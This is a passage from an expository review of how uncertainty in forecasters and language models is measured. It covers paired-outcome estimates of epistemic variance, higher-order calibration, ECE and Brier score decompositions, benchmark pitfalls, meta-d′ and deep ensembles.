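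- **Guarantees about averages.** Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, discuss a method that gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. It can guarantee that 90% of these sets contain the right answer on average, as long as new cases resemble the ones used to tune it. The same guarantee for each specific case is impossible without assumptions about the data. Guarantees for groups chosen in advance are possible, but need more data. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes describe the average guarantee as if it were "personalized".
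- **Comparisons between forecasters.** If the bag does contain trick coins, someone who inspects them will say 0% or 100% and always be right. A proper scoring rule will then rank this person above Bob. Outcomes can thus show that Bob lacks some information, but only once somebody else has it.

### Tossing each coin twice

The referee can settle the disagreement between Alice and Bob by tossing each coin twice before throwing it away.

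| Result of two tosses | If every coin is fair | If every coin is a trick coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% | 50% |
| Heads, tails | 25% | 0% |
| Tails, heads | 25% | 0% |
| Tails, tails | 25% | 50% |

A coin's two tosses match half the time if Alice is right and every time if Bob is right. If any coin's two tosses differ, Bob is wrong. If all the coins are fair, the chance that ten coins in a row all give matching tosses is 1 in 1,024.

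The pairs also measure the epistemic uncertainty. For a coin with heads probability p, the probability of two heads is p². The covariance of the two tosses, across the whole bag, is the share of coins that give two heads minus the square of the overall share of heads:

E[p²] − (E[p])² = Var(p).

It is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for fair coins and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for trick coins. The right-hand side is the epistemic variance, which is the variance of the true probabilities among coins that the forecaster can't tell apart.

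Pairs can isolate regret too. With a single toss, the expected squared error of a forecast f mixes the regret, (p − f)², with the randomness of the toss. With two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂, one can instead multiply the two errors:

E[(y₁ − f)(y₂ − f)] = (p − f)².

The randomness cancels, leaving only the regret. For a forecast of 0.5, the product is 0.25 when the tosses agree and −0.25 when they don't. One coin's product is far too noisy to reveal that coin's regret, but averaging the products over many coins reveals the average regret. This works even if the forecasts are badly calibrated.

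Pairs of tosses also avoid the problem with loss functions. The expected penalty for a report scored against two tosses depends on both the mean of p and the mean of p², so a loss can reward an honest report of the mean and the variance. This doesn't contradict what Bengs and colleagues say about priors. A single coin has one fixed heads probability, and no frequency corresponds to a belief about it. Pairs measure how much that probability varies across a population of coins that the forecaster treats alike, which does correspond to a frequency.

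### Training a model on pairs

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a training method. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a model to predict both, letting it see the first before it predicts the second. They compare the model to a student who peeks at someone else's paper, which helps if the student doesn't know the answer but doesn't help an expert.

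To measure how much the model relies on peeking, they take an answer y and compare its probability before and after the model sees y as the first answer:

epistemic variance = P(y) × [P(y after seeing y) − P(y)].

Alice would still say 50% after seeing one toss land heads, which gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. Bob would move to 100%, which gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model whose predictions of pairs are calibrated gives the correct average probability and the correct epistemic variance for each group of inputs that it treats alike.

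The variance also limits how far the model's probabilities can be from the true ones. Suppose a calibrated model gives 50% for many coins and reports an epistemic variance of 0.0005. Then at least 95% of those coins have a true heads probability within 10 percentage points of 50%. For yes-or-no outcomes, Johnson and colleagues show how to build useful intervals around the predictions of a badly calibrated model. Their method needs a separate set of paired answers but no assumptions about the process. Barber's limit does not apply because it assumes that two outcomes are never seen for the same input. The guarantee still holds only on average over inputs, and some individual intervals will be wrong.

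Johnson and colleagues tested the method on language with a small model trained from scratch to answer requests about the digits of π. The correct answers were randomly chosen true statements, such as "That's an even number" or a spelling of the digit. The model could give a sentence a low probability because it didn't know the digit or because many other statements were also true. Dividing the sentence's probability before the model sees an answer by its probability afterward separates these two reasons. The ratio is 1 if the model already knows the correct distribution of answers, and lower if seeing an answer teaches it something.

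The model had not learned digit 2,506. It gave a sentence spelling out "seven" a probability of 0.2%, which rose to 2.4% once it saw that sentence as the first answer. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.09, close to the one-in-ten chance of guessing a digit. For "That's an even number" the ratio was 0.53, close to the chance of guessing whether a digit is even. Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the theoretical limit of one minus the average ratio. Some ratios were above 1, which can't happen if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated. The few very large ratios came mostly from malformed sentences.

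In another test, a model learned to navigate a simulated frozen lake by imitating experts who always knew which patch of ice was unsafe. The model could see the patch only half the time. Plain imitation would lead it to cross at random when the patch was hidden, because the experts often crossed the lake. Training on pairs of expert routes that avoided the same patch let the method account for the chance that crossing was unsafe, and it chose routes around the lake instead.

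### From the variance to the whole distribution

Two tosses per coin reveal the mean and variance of the coins' probabilities of heads, but bags with the same mean and variance can still differ. Suppose half the coins in one bag land heads 25% of the time and the other half 75% of the time. In a second bag, three quarters of the coins are fair, one eighth have two heads and one eighth have two tails. Two tosses of the same coin agree 62.5% of the time in both bags. It takes four tosses per coin to tell the bags apart, because all four match for 32.0% of the coins in the first bag and 34.4% in the second.

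*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends calibration to second-order distributions, which are distributions over possible probabilities. For example, a model may give a 50% chance that a bone in an X-ray needs a cast, either because such scans are ambiguous or because they are a mixture of clear cases that the model can't tell apart. A model is higher-order calibrated if, among all the inputs for which it reports the same second-order distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty in that group, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty equals the spread of the true probabilities within the group.

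Nobody observes the true probabilities directly, so Ahdritz and colleagues use several independent labels per input. With k labels, they can check whether the model predicts the frequency of every combination of k labels. For yes-or-no questions, these frequencies determine the first k moments of the distribution of p, the true probability of "yes". These moments are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k. As k grows, the test approaches the full definition, with a remaining error proportional to 1/√k. With 100 labels per input, this error is at most 5 percentage points on average.

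The number of labels needed depends on the measure of uncertainty. Pairs of labels are enough if aleatoric uncertainty is the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 in both of the bags just described. Shannon entropy requires more labels because its average differs between the bags, at 0.81 bits for the biased coins and 0.75 bits for the mixed bag.

The number of inputs matters too. With two possible labels, about 1,000 pairs per group of inputs are enough, by one of their bounds, to estimate that group's pair frequencies to within 0.1 in their distance measure with 95% confidence. The bound rises to about 8,200 pairs with ten labels.

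Higher-order calibration, like ordinary calibration, is a property of groups. A model that puts every X-ray into one group and reports the overall distribution is perfectly higher-order calibrated, even though it doesn't distinguish between patients. Its reported epistemic uncertainty is large, which is correct for a model that doesn't use the scans, but a better model could reduce it with the same data.

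The labels must also be independent draws from the process the model is meant to predict. Crowdsourcing projects can ask several people about the same image, and a developer training a small model to imitate a large one can query the large one many times. But if a model is meant to predict whether a bone is broken, a second doctor's reading of the X-ray only adds another opinion. If all doctors misread a certain kind of fracture, their labels will agree and the model will learn to predict the misreading with no apparent uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that some outcomes, such as what later happens to a patient, occur only once.

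### Checking a system's reported variance

Many systems report a mean m and a variance σ² instead of a full second-order distribution. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) studied how many pairs it takes to check both numbers. Their error measure adds the gap between m and the actual frequency of the outcome to the gap between m² + σ² and how often both outcomes in a pair are positive. If the bag contains only fair coins, Bob's mean is correct, but he expects two heads from half the coins and gets them from a quarter, so his error is 0.25.

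When a system gives almost every input a slightly different score, each group contains a single input, so there is nothing to average and the estimate may not improve with more data. Ciosek and colleagues solve this by adding a small amount of random noise to the scores, which blends neighbouring groups. The error of their estimate then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of pairs, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many pairs. They prove that no method can do better than 1/√n. Their method achieves the same rate for ordinary calibration, so the main extra requirement is the second label. The result applies to the noisy scores, not the original ones, so the system would have to use the noisy scores in practice.

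*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test called epistemic calibration that needs only one outcome per input. The test groups inputs by the second-order distribution that the model outputs, and checks whether the frequency of the outcome in each group equals the mean of that distribution. It can detect when a model gives a mean probability of 80% in two groups of cases, one with a narrow spread and one with a wide spread, but is right only 60% of the time in the wide group.

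The test doesn't check whether the spread is the right size. Hoarau also writes the test as a comparison between the reported variance and the average squared distance of the model's individual predictions from the observed frequency. That average always equals the reported variance plus the squared error of the mean, so the two match whenever the mean is right. Alice and Bob would both pass, whichever kind of coin is in the bag.

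### Questions with one right answer

Repeats help little with the painter's birth year, because all of the uncertainty is epistemic. Checking the claim that the painter was born in 1961 is like flipping one of Bob's trick coins, since a second look at the birth certificate will show the same year as the first.

The problem of second-order reports also disappears, because the true probability can only be 0 or 1. A belief with a mean of 70% must put 70% of its weight on 1 and 30% on 0, so the percentage determines the whole distribution. An ordinary proper scoring rule is then enough to reward an honest report of that percentage.

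Pairs can still help when a fact has many wordings, as in the π experiment, because they separate uncertainty about the fact from variety in how people word it. If every correct answer were just the digit, the second answer would always repeat the first, so the probability after peeking would be 1. The ratio would then equal the model's original probability for that digit, which the model could have reported without pairs. Asking a language model the same question twice doesn't produce such a pair, because both answers come from the model and not from the source it is meant to match.

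Suppose a system says 70% for 100 questions about painters and is right on 70 of them. This doesn't show whether 70% was the right confidence for a particular painter. The system may have had no information that could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. Or perhaps half the questions were about well-known painters, where it was right 90% of the time, and half were about obscure ones, where it was right 50% of the time. Checking the two halves separately would show that the system should have said 50% for an obscure painter. But each half might also be a mixture, and splitting them further raises the reference class problem and leaves fewer questions in each class from which to estimate a frequency.

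## What does accuracy on held-out questions measure?

The painter model is right on 70% of the held-out questions where it says it is 90% sure. This comparison is popular because it needs only questions with known answers. However, the 70% can change with the choice of questions, how a researcher groups the answers, and the quality of the answer key.

### Running a calibration test

To run a calibration test, a researcher grades a system's answers and sorts them into bins of similar stated confidence. The researcher then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers in that bin that are correct. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point per bin. The points lie on the diagonal if the system is calibrated and below it if the system is overconfident.

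Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026. They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. The model then tried to prove or disprove them, and a computer checked its proofs. The researchers removed 13 unsuitable problems, leaving 87.

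| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) | 47.7 points |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) | 56.8 points |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) | 54.8 points |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) | 45.0 points |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) | 90.0 points |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

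ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|.

Here it is 0.513, or about 51 percentage points. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the problems, but it solved only 9. It was still more likely to solve the problems it was more confident about, with an AUROC of 0.714.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge about their ten-bin version in *ConfidenceBench*. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model says 90% on 50 questions and gets 15 right, and says 30% on another 50 and gets 45 right. With a single bin, the ECE is 0 because average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, but with two bins, one for each confidence level, it is 0.6.

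Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because chance alone produces gaps. If a perfectly calibrated system says 70% on ten questions, the share it gets right will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average. With one answer per bin, the average gap is 42 points, since the share can only be 0% or 100%.

### Two perfectly calibrated models

Two perfectly calibrated systems can differ in how useful their confidence is. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A's confidence is 60% on every question, and it gets 60 right. Model B's confidence is 90% on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right. Both models get 60 answers right and have an ECE of 0, but only Model B's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check.

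The two models have different Brier scores. Model A's score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model B's score is 0.09 on the questions where its stated probability is 90% and 0.21 on the others, for an average of 0.15.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which show where the difference comes from. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the success rate in each group, so 0 is best. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's success rate and the overall success rate. Base uncertainty is the overall success rate times the overall failure rate.

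| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 |
| Base uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score (reliability − resolution + base uncertainty) | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, split the Brier score more simply, into calibration error plus a refinement score. Refinement is the average variance of the outcomes within each group, which equals base uncertainty minus resolution. They argue that expertise is the ability to sort cases into groups with similar outcomes, whereas calibration concerns only the probability assigned to each group. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that the logarithmic score splits in the same way.

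Miscalibrated probabilities are easy to correct. If it rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, one can replace each 70% with 40%. Foster and Hart prove that a similar correction works without hindsight, by replacing each day's forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration error, whatever the weather.

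The conjectures show how much of a score can come from the labels. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had a Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% to every problem. Replacing each probability with the success rate in its bin would have lowered the score to about 0.083. Assigning every problem the overall success rate, 10.3%, would have given 0.093. Nearly all of the improvement would therefore come from lowering overall confidence, and the model's ability to sort the problems would add only 0.01.

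Even Model B may give the same confidence to different kinds of question, as a system might with well-known and obscure painters. Suppose half of the 50 questions it answers with 90% confidence are of a kind it always gets right, and half are of a kind it gets right 80% of the time. It still gets 45 right, so it is still calibrated. A model that could tell the two kinds apart would give confidences of 100% and 80%, which would lower the Brier score on these questions from 0.09 to 0.08. Statisticians call this difference grouping loss. It equals the variance of the real success rates within the group, which is 0.1² = 0.01 here.

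### The cost of declining to answer

Discrimination matters most when a system should avoid giving wrong answers. Model B can reduce its wrong answers from 40 to 5 by declining every question where its confidence is 30%, though it also loses 15 of its 60 right answers. Model A's confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so to get down to 5 wrong answers it would have to decline seven eighths of the questions at random, losing about seven eighths of its right answers.

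Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that language models face a similar loss. In their view, models have become more accurate on factual questions mainly by learning more facts, rather than by getting better at recognising which facts they don't know. They conjecture that models may lack the information needed to completely separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

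The researchers simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, to show how many right answers a system can lose when it discards answers to reduce errors. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble published results from real models, and then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. The AUROC was 0.71. To cut wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5%, the simulated system had to discard 52% of its right answers.

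For every 100 questions, the system would give 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, instead of 75 right and 25 wrong, and would decline the other 59. About 12% of the answers it gave would be wrong. With the same two distributions, reducing that share to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers.

The 52% is therefore simulated, but the AUROC of 0.71 is realistic. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found that AUROCs on factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of the studies, the average was 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. They calculate that a model with an AUROC of 0.85 would still lose about 28% of its right answers, and that the loss would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

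Some researchers think that models represent which of their answers are true, and that better probes of their internal activations could find this information. Yona and colleagues doubt that one such signal exists for every obscure fact, partly because probes trained on some questions often work poorly on others. A system that must either answer or decline will withhold some right answers, so they recommend that it give uncertain answers with a suitable hedge. A user would then receive all 75 right answers, along with some guidance about which answers to check.

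### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Model A could pass a calibration test because it knew how often it was right overall, but a forecaster can pass with even less knowledge. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed calibration as a test of forecasters in 1982. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) recounts that he showed a true expert will never fail it. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can also make forecasts that are calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

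One way to do this is to allow only certain forecasts, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and record how often it rained after each one. It can't have rained less often than forecast on the 0% days, or more often than forecast on the 100% days. So unless some forecast has been exactly right so far, there must be two neighbouring forecasts where it rained more often than forecast after the lower one and less often than forecast after the higher one. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, with odds chosen so that the expected changes in their errors nearly cancel out, whether or not it rains.

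The random choice is essential. If the forecaster followed a fixed rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 points.

More sophisticated tests have the same weakness. In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) showed that a forecaster can pass without knowing the true probabilities, on any test that gives a pass or a fail based on the forecasts and outcomes and never fails someone who announces the true probabilities. The argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew nature's strategy could pass by announcing the true probabilities. By the minimax theorem, a player who has a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies also has a single random strategy that does well against all of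 them, and the forecaster can use that strategy to pass.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) notes that there are tests an ignorant forecaster can't pass, but these rely on what the forecaster would predict after different possible events. A forecaster who only announces a probability for tomorrow doesn't provide those predictions.

These strategies require the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast, but a language model usually gets no feedback during a held-out test. It would have to imitate Model A instead, and to do that it would need a good estimate of its own accuracy on that kind of question.

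A pass mark for the Brier score doesn't solve the problem either, because someone who knows nothing about coins can match an expert on fair tosses by always saying 50%. A score is more informative when two forecasters answer the same questions.

### Ranking forecasters on shared questions

Recall that the expected Brier penalty for a forecast is its regret plus q(1 − q), where q is the event's real probability. If two forecasters give probabilities f and g for the same event, the irreducible term q(1 − q) cancels out, and the expected difference between their penalties is

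(f − q)² − (g − q)²,

which is the difference in their regret. A researcher can estimate this difference by averaging the actual score differences over many questions, without knowing q for any of them. The result shows which forecaster was closer to the real probabilities, but not how close either of them was.

The estimate is noisy. If the real probability is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.22 for a forecast of 60% and 0.25 for a forecast of 90%, so the 60% forecast is better by 0.03 on average. On a single question, however, its penalty is 0.15 higher if the event happens and 0.45 lower if it doesn't. It would take more than 300 such questions for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

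Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems with people on the same questions. In spring 2026, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots on 99 questions about upcoming events, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. It picked the ten bots from 173 by their results on other questions, so luck on these 99 couldn't affect the selection. It also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The irreducible part of the expected score cancels in the same way when the teams are compared.

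In spring 2026, the bot team scored −1.25 against the professionals, where 0 means equal performance, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team at the time scored −20.03, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer 2026 tournament was even closer than the spring one. The bot team scored −0.26, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

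Comparisons with bots can give different results for teams and individuals. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, but only four did by summer. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* used another benchmark to compare AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records, and its results broadly agreed with the team results.

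### The choice of questions

A test score applies to the questions in the test. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions of four kinds: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They gave these to 15 models. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367.

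ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on accuracy. A model that says 80% and is always right has a Brier score of 0.04, although its confidence is 20 points too low. A model that says 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 was in fact underconfident on all four kinds of question, despite its low Brier score.

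Other 2026 results show strong overconfidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited AI agents answering questions. When the evidence was easy to find, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with confidence between 90% and 100%. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 83% were right. When the evidence was buried, 118 of its 123 answers were still in that range, and 81% of those were right.

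High accuracy can hide overconfidence. A model that always says 95% looks almost calibrated on questions where it is right 94% of the time, but its expected calibration error is 0.45 on questions where it is right half the time. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025 on five sets of questions. The models often gave confidences above 85% even when they were wrong, and their calibration was especially poor on difficult sets.

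Mei and colleagues also found that longer reasoning made models more confident in their wrong answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting. These findings are compatible because reasoning can improve the Brier score by making more answers right, even if it also makes the model more confident in its remaining mistakes.

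Calibration can also disappear when users ask different questions from those in the test (distribution shift). Model B gives 90% confidence both on questions it always gets right and on questions it gets right 80% of the time, so it is calibrated on a test with equal numbers of each. If users ask only the harder kind, the same model will still give 90% confidence but be right 80% of the time, and a grouping loss that the test couldn't detect becomes a calibration error.

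The way a researcher asks for confidence matters too. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected answers and stated confidence percentages from 33 models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Twenty of the models had also taken another test, which asked them to keep or withdraw each answer. Across these 20 models, the AUROCs on the two tests were uncorrelated. The tests also used different questions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of how confidence was asked for, but it shows that a good result on one test may not carry over to another.

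### Faulty questions and grading

A calibration test also depends on a correct answer key. Suppose 4% of the key's answers are wrong. A system that gives 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time will appear to be right only about 95% of the time. As a system becomes more accurate, errors in the key account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes.

Khaitan and colleagues removed 13 of the 100 conjectures. Eight had already been solved before the model gave its probabilities, three had no clear true-or-false answer, and the model solved the other two only because the questions left out conditions that the original problems required. One of those two questions allowed a constant to be zero, which made its equation impose no real condition. Without these removals, the success rate would have been 13 out of 100 instead of 9 out of 87. Under the different ways of counting that Khaitan and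 colleagues tried, the ECE stayed between 0.49 and 0.52, but the AUROC ranged from 0.660 to 0.718.

Software can also introduce errors. When Cacioli's program failed to find a confidence in a model's response, it recorded 50%. This happened for 980 of the 1,500 responses from GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The first version of the study reported an AUROC of 0.530, barely better than chance, and described the model's confidence as anomalous. The AUROC rose to 0.800 when Cacioli used only the 518 responses with a real confidence and a readable answer.

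Refusals raise a similar problem. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse difficult questions. But most refusals on the questions about books were about copyright, so the scoring counted a model's unwillingness to quote a book as uncertainty about the words.

### Discrimination and the difficulty of the task

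AUROC ignores the general level of confidence, but it can depend on how difficult the task is. Suppose a system has to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. In signal detection theory, a standard psychological model of such decisions, each sentence produces some internal evidence. This evidence follows one bell curve for positive sentences and another for negative sentences. The distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). The system chooses "positive" if the evidence is above a cut-off, and is more confident the further the evidence is from it.

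If d′ is 1 and the cut-off is halfway between the curves, the system is right 69% of the time and its AUROC is about 0.66. If d′ is 3, it is right 93% of the time and its AUROC is about 0.90. The system uses its evidence equally well in both cases, but on the easier task its wrong answers occur mostly when the evidence is close to the cut-off, where confidence is low.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) recommends a measure from psychology that corrects for this. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer using all the available evidence would need to produce the system's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the system's actual d′ gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the answers, and a lower value means that some of it is lost.

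One study tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks, with at least 10,000 sentences per task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so no model made full use of its evidence. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. In one comparison, the model with the highest AUROC did not have the highest M-ratio.

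| Model and task | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508, judging whether a sentence was spoken or written | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

DeepSeek's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than Mistral's did, which is what matters to someone deciding which answers to trust. Mistral had weaker evidence but used it better when setting its confidence, a result that matters to someone studying how well a model can judge its own answers.

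The correction depends on the bell-curve model, which fits two-way choices better than open questions such as a painter's birth year. Servajean and Servajean also acknowledge recent evidence that the M-ratio isn't fully independent of task performance or of a general tendency towards high or low confidence. AUROC doesn't always rise with accuracy. In Cacioli's data, the models' average accuracy was lowest on applied and professional subjects, but their average AUROC was highest there.

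Comparing two models on the same questions can show why AUROC has changed. AUROC rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Claude Opus 4.5. Cacioli looked at the questions that Opus 4.1 had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Opus 4.5 answered 35% of them correctly, and its confidence in the answers it still got wrong was 7.9 points lower on average.

AUROC rose even more between Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, from 0.565 to 0.771, but mostly for a different reason. The newer model corrected 83% of the older model's mistakes and was only 2.7 points less confident in those that remained, a change that could be due to chance. It also gave wrong answers to 32 questions that the older model had answered correctly, and its average confidence in those answers was 91%.

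## What does disagreement among several models measure?

Five separately trained models answered the question about the painter, and two of them (40%) said 1961. A researcher can calculate this percentage without an answer key, which makes disagreement an attractive measure for questions that nobody has answered yet. The idea is that models with plenty of relevant training data should reach the same answer, while models that have to guess will guess differently. But models can also agree because they all learned the same mistake.

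### How to build and read an ensemble

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks with the same design and training data. Each network starts from different random weights and is trained on the data in a different order. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, so the networks end up with different ones. Their predictions agree where training examples are dense, because every network has to fit those examples, but can differ where examples are sparse.

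To make a prediction, the developer runs the input through every member and averages the results. If the task is to forecast a number, each member usually gives a mean and a variance. The average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty.

According to *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026), an ensemble of N networks takes N times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Dropout sampling needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, say 20%, at each training step. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but if they leave it on, the network gives a slightly different answer on each run, and they can treat the runs as members of an ensemble.

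The ideal Bayesian prediction averages over every possible network, weighted by its posterior probability. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), researchers can compute this posterior only for the simplest networks, so they approximate it for the rest. The Laplace approximation trains one network and fits a bell curve around its weights. Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves through possible weight settings, visiting the more plausible ones more often. Some researchers also treat the members of a deep ensemble as rough samples from the posterior.

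When the members give probabilities, researchers usually split the entropy of the average prediction:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + mutual information.

Suppose five models each give a probability that the painter was born in 1961. For a yes-or-no question like this, a prediction of p has an entropy of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The mutual information measures how much the models disagree. It is how much the outcome is expected to reveal about which model is right, assuming that one of them is and that each is equally likely to be.

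| Members' probabilities | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.58 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

All uncertainty about a birth year is epistemic, so the usual interpretation of average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty is wrong here. In the second row, all five models lack the answer, and their uncertainty is misclassified as aleatoric. In the third row, all five may have learned the answer from the same website, and the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero whether or not the website was correct.

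### The error that averaging removes

For numerical forecasts, a short identity shows what disagreement measures. Let f be a member's forecast, f̄ the ensemble's average forecast and μ the true mean. Averaging over the members,

average of (f − μ)² = (f̄ − μ)² + average of (f − f̄)².

The left side is the regret of a typical member, and the right side is the ensemble's regret plus the members' spread. The spread is therefore exactly how much averaging reduces regret, and it does not measure the error that remains. In the valley example, where the spread is 0.25, a typical member's regret is 0.25 higher than the ensemble's, whether the ensemble's regret is 0 or 16.

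Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- Approximation error, when no network of the chosen design can represent the true pattern.
- Estimation bias, when the design could represent the pattern, but limited data and techniques that keep the network simple pull it towards a wrong answer on average.
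- Data uncertainty, because a different sample of training data would have produced a different network.
- Procedural uncertainty, because different starting weights or a different data order would have too.
- Distributional uncertainty, when the system faces conditions unlike those in its training data.

Approximation error and estimation bias affect all members alike, so they don't add to the spread. Jiménez and colleagues show that they end up in the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty instead. A common training loss for a member that predicts a mean m and a variance v is (y − m)²/(2v) + log(v)/2, where y is the observed value. For a fixed m, the average loss is lowest when v equals the expected squared error, σ² + (μ − m)², which includes the regret as well as the noise. Suppose temperatures at a sheltered site have a true mean of 5 °C and a variance of 1, but every member smooths over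 the local warmth and forecasts 3 °C. Each member then learns a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and the spread is 0. The total of 5 is correct, but all of it is counted as aleatoric. Someone who trusted the split would conclude that further readings couldn't help, although they could remove up to four fifths of the expected squared error.

An ensemble's spread also leaves out data uncertainty, in this case because all its networks are trained on the same readings. Suppose two networks would forecast 4 °C and 6 °C if trained on one possible set of readings, and 0 °C and 2 °C if trained on another, equally likely set. The variance of all four forecasts is 5, of which 1 comes from differences between networks trained on the same set and 4 comes from differences between the sets. An ensemble trained on either set would have a spread of 1.

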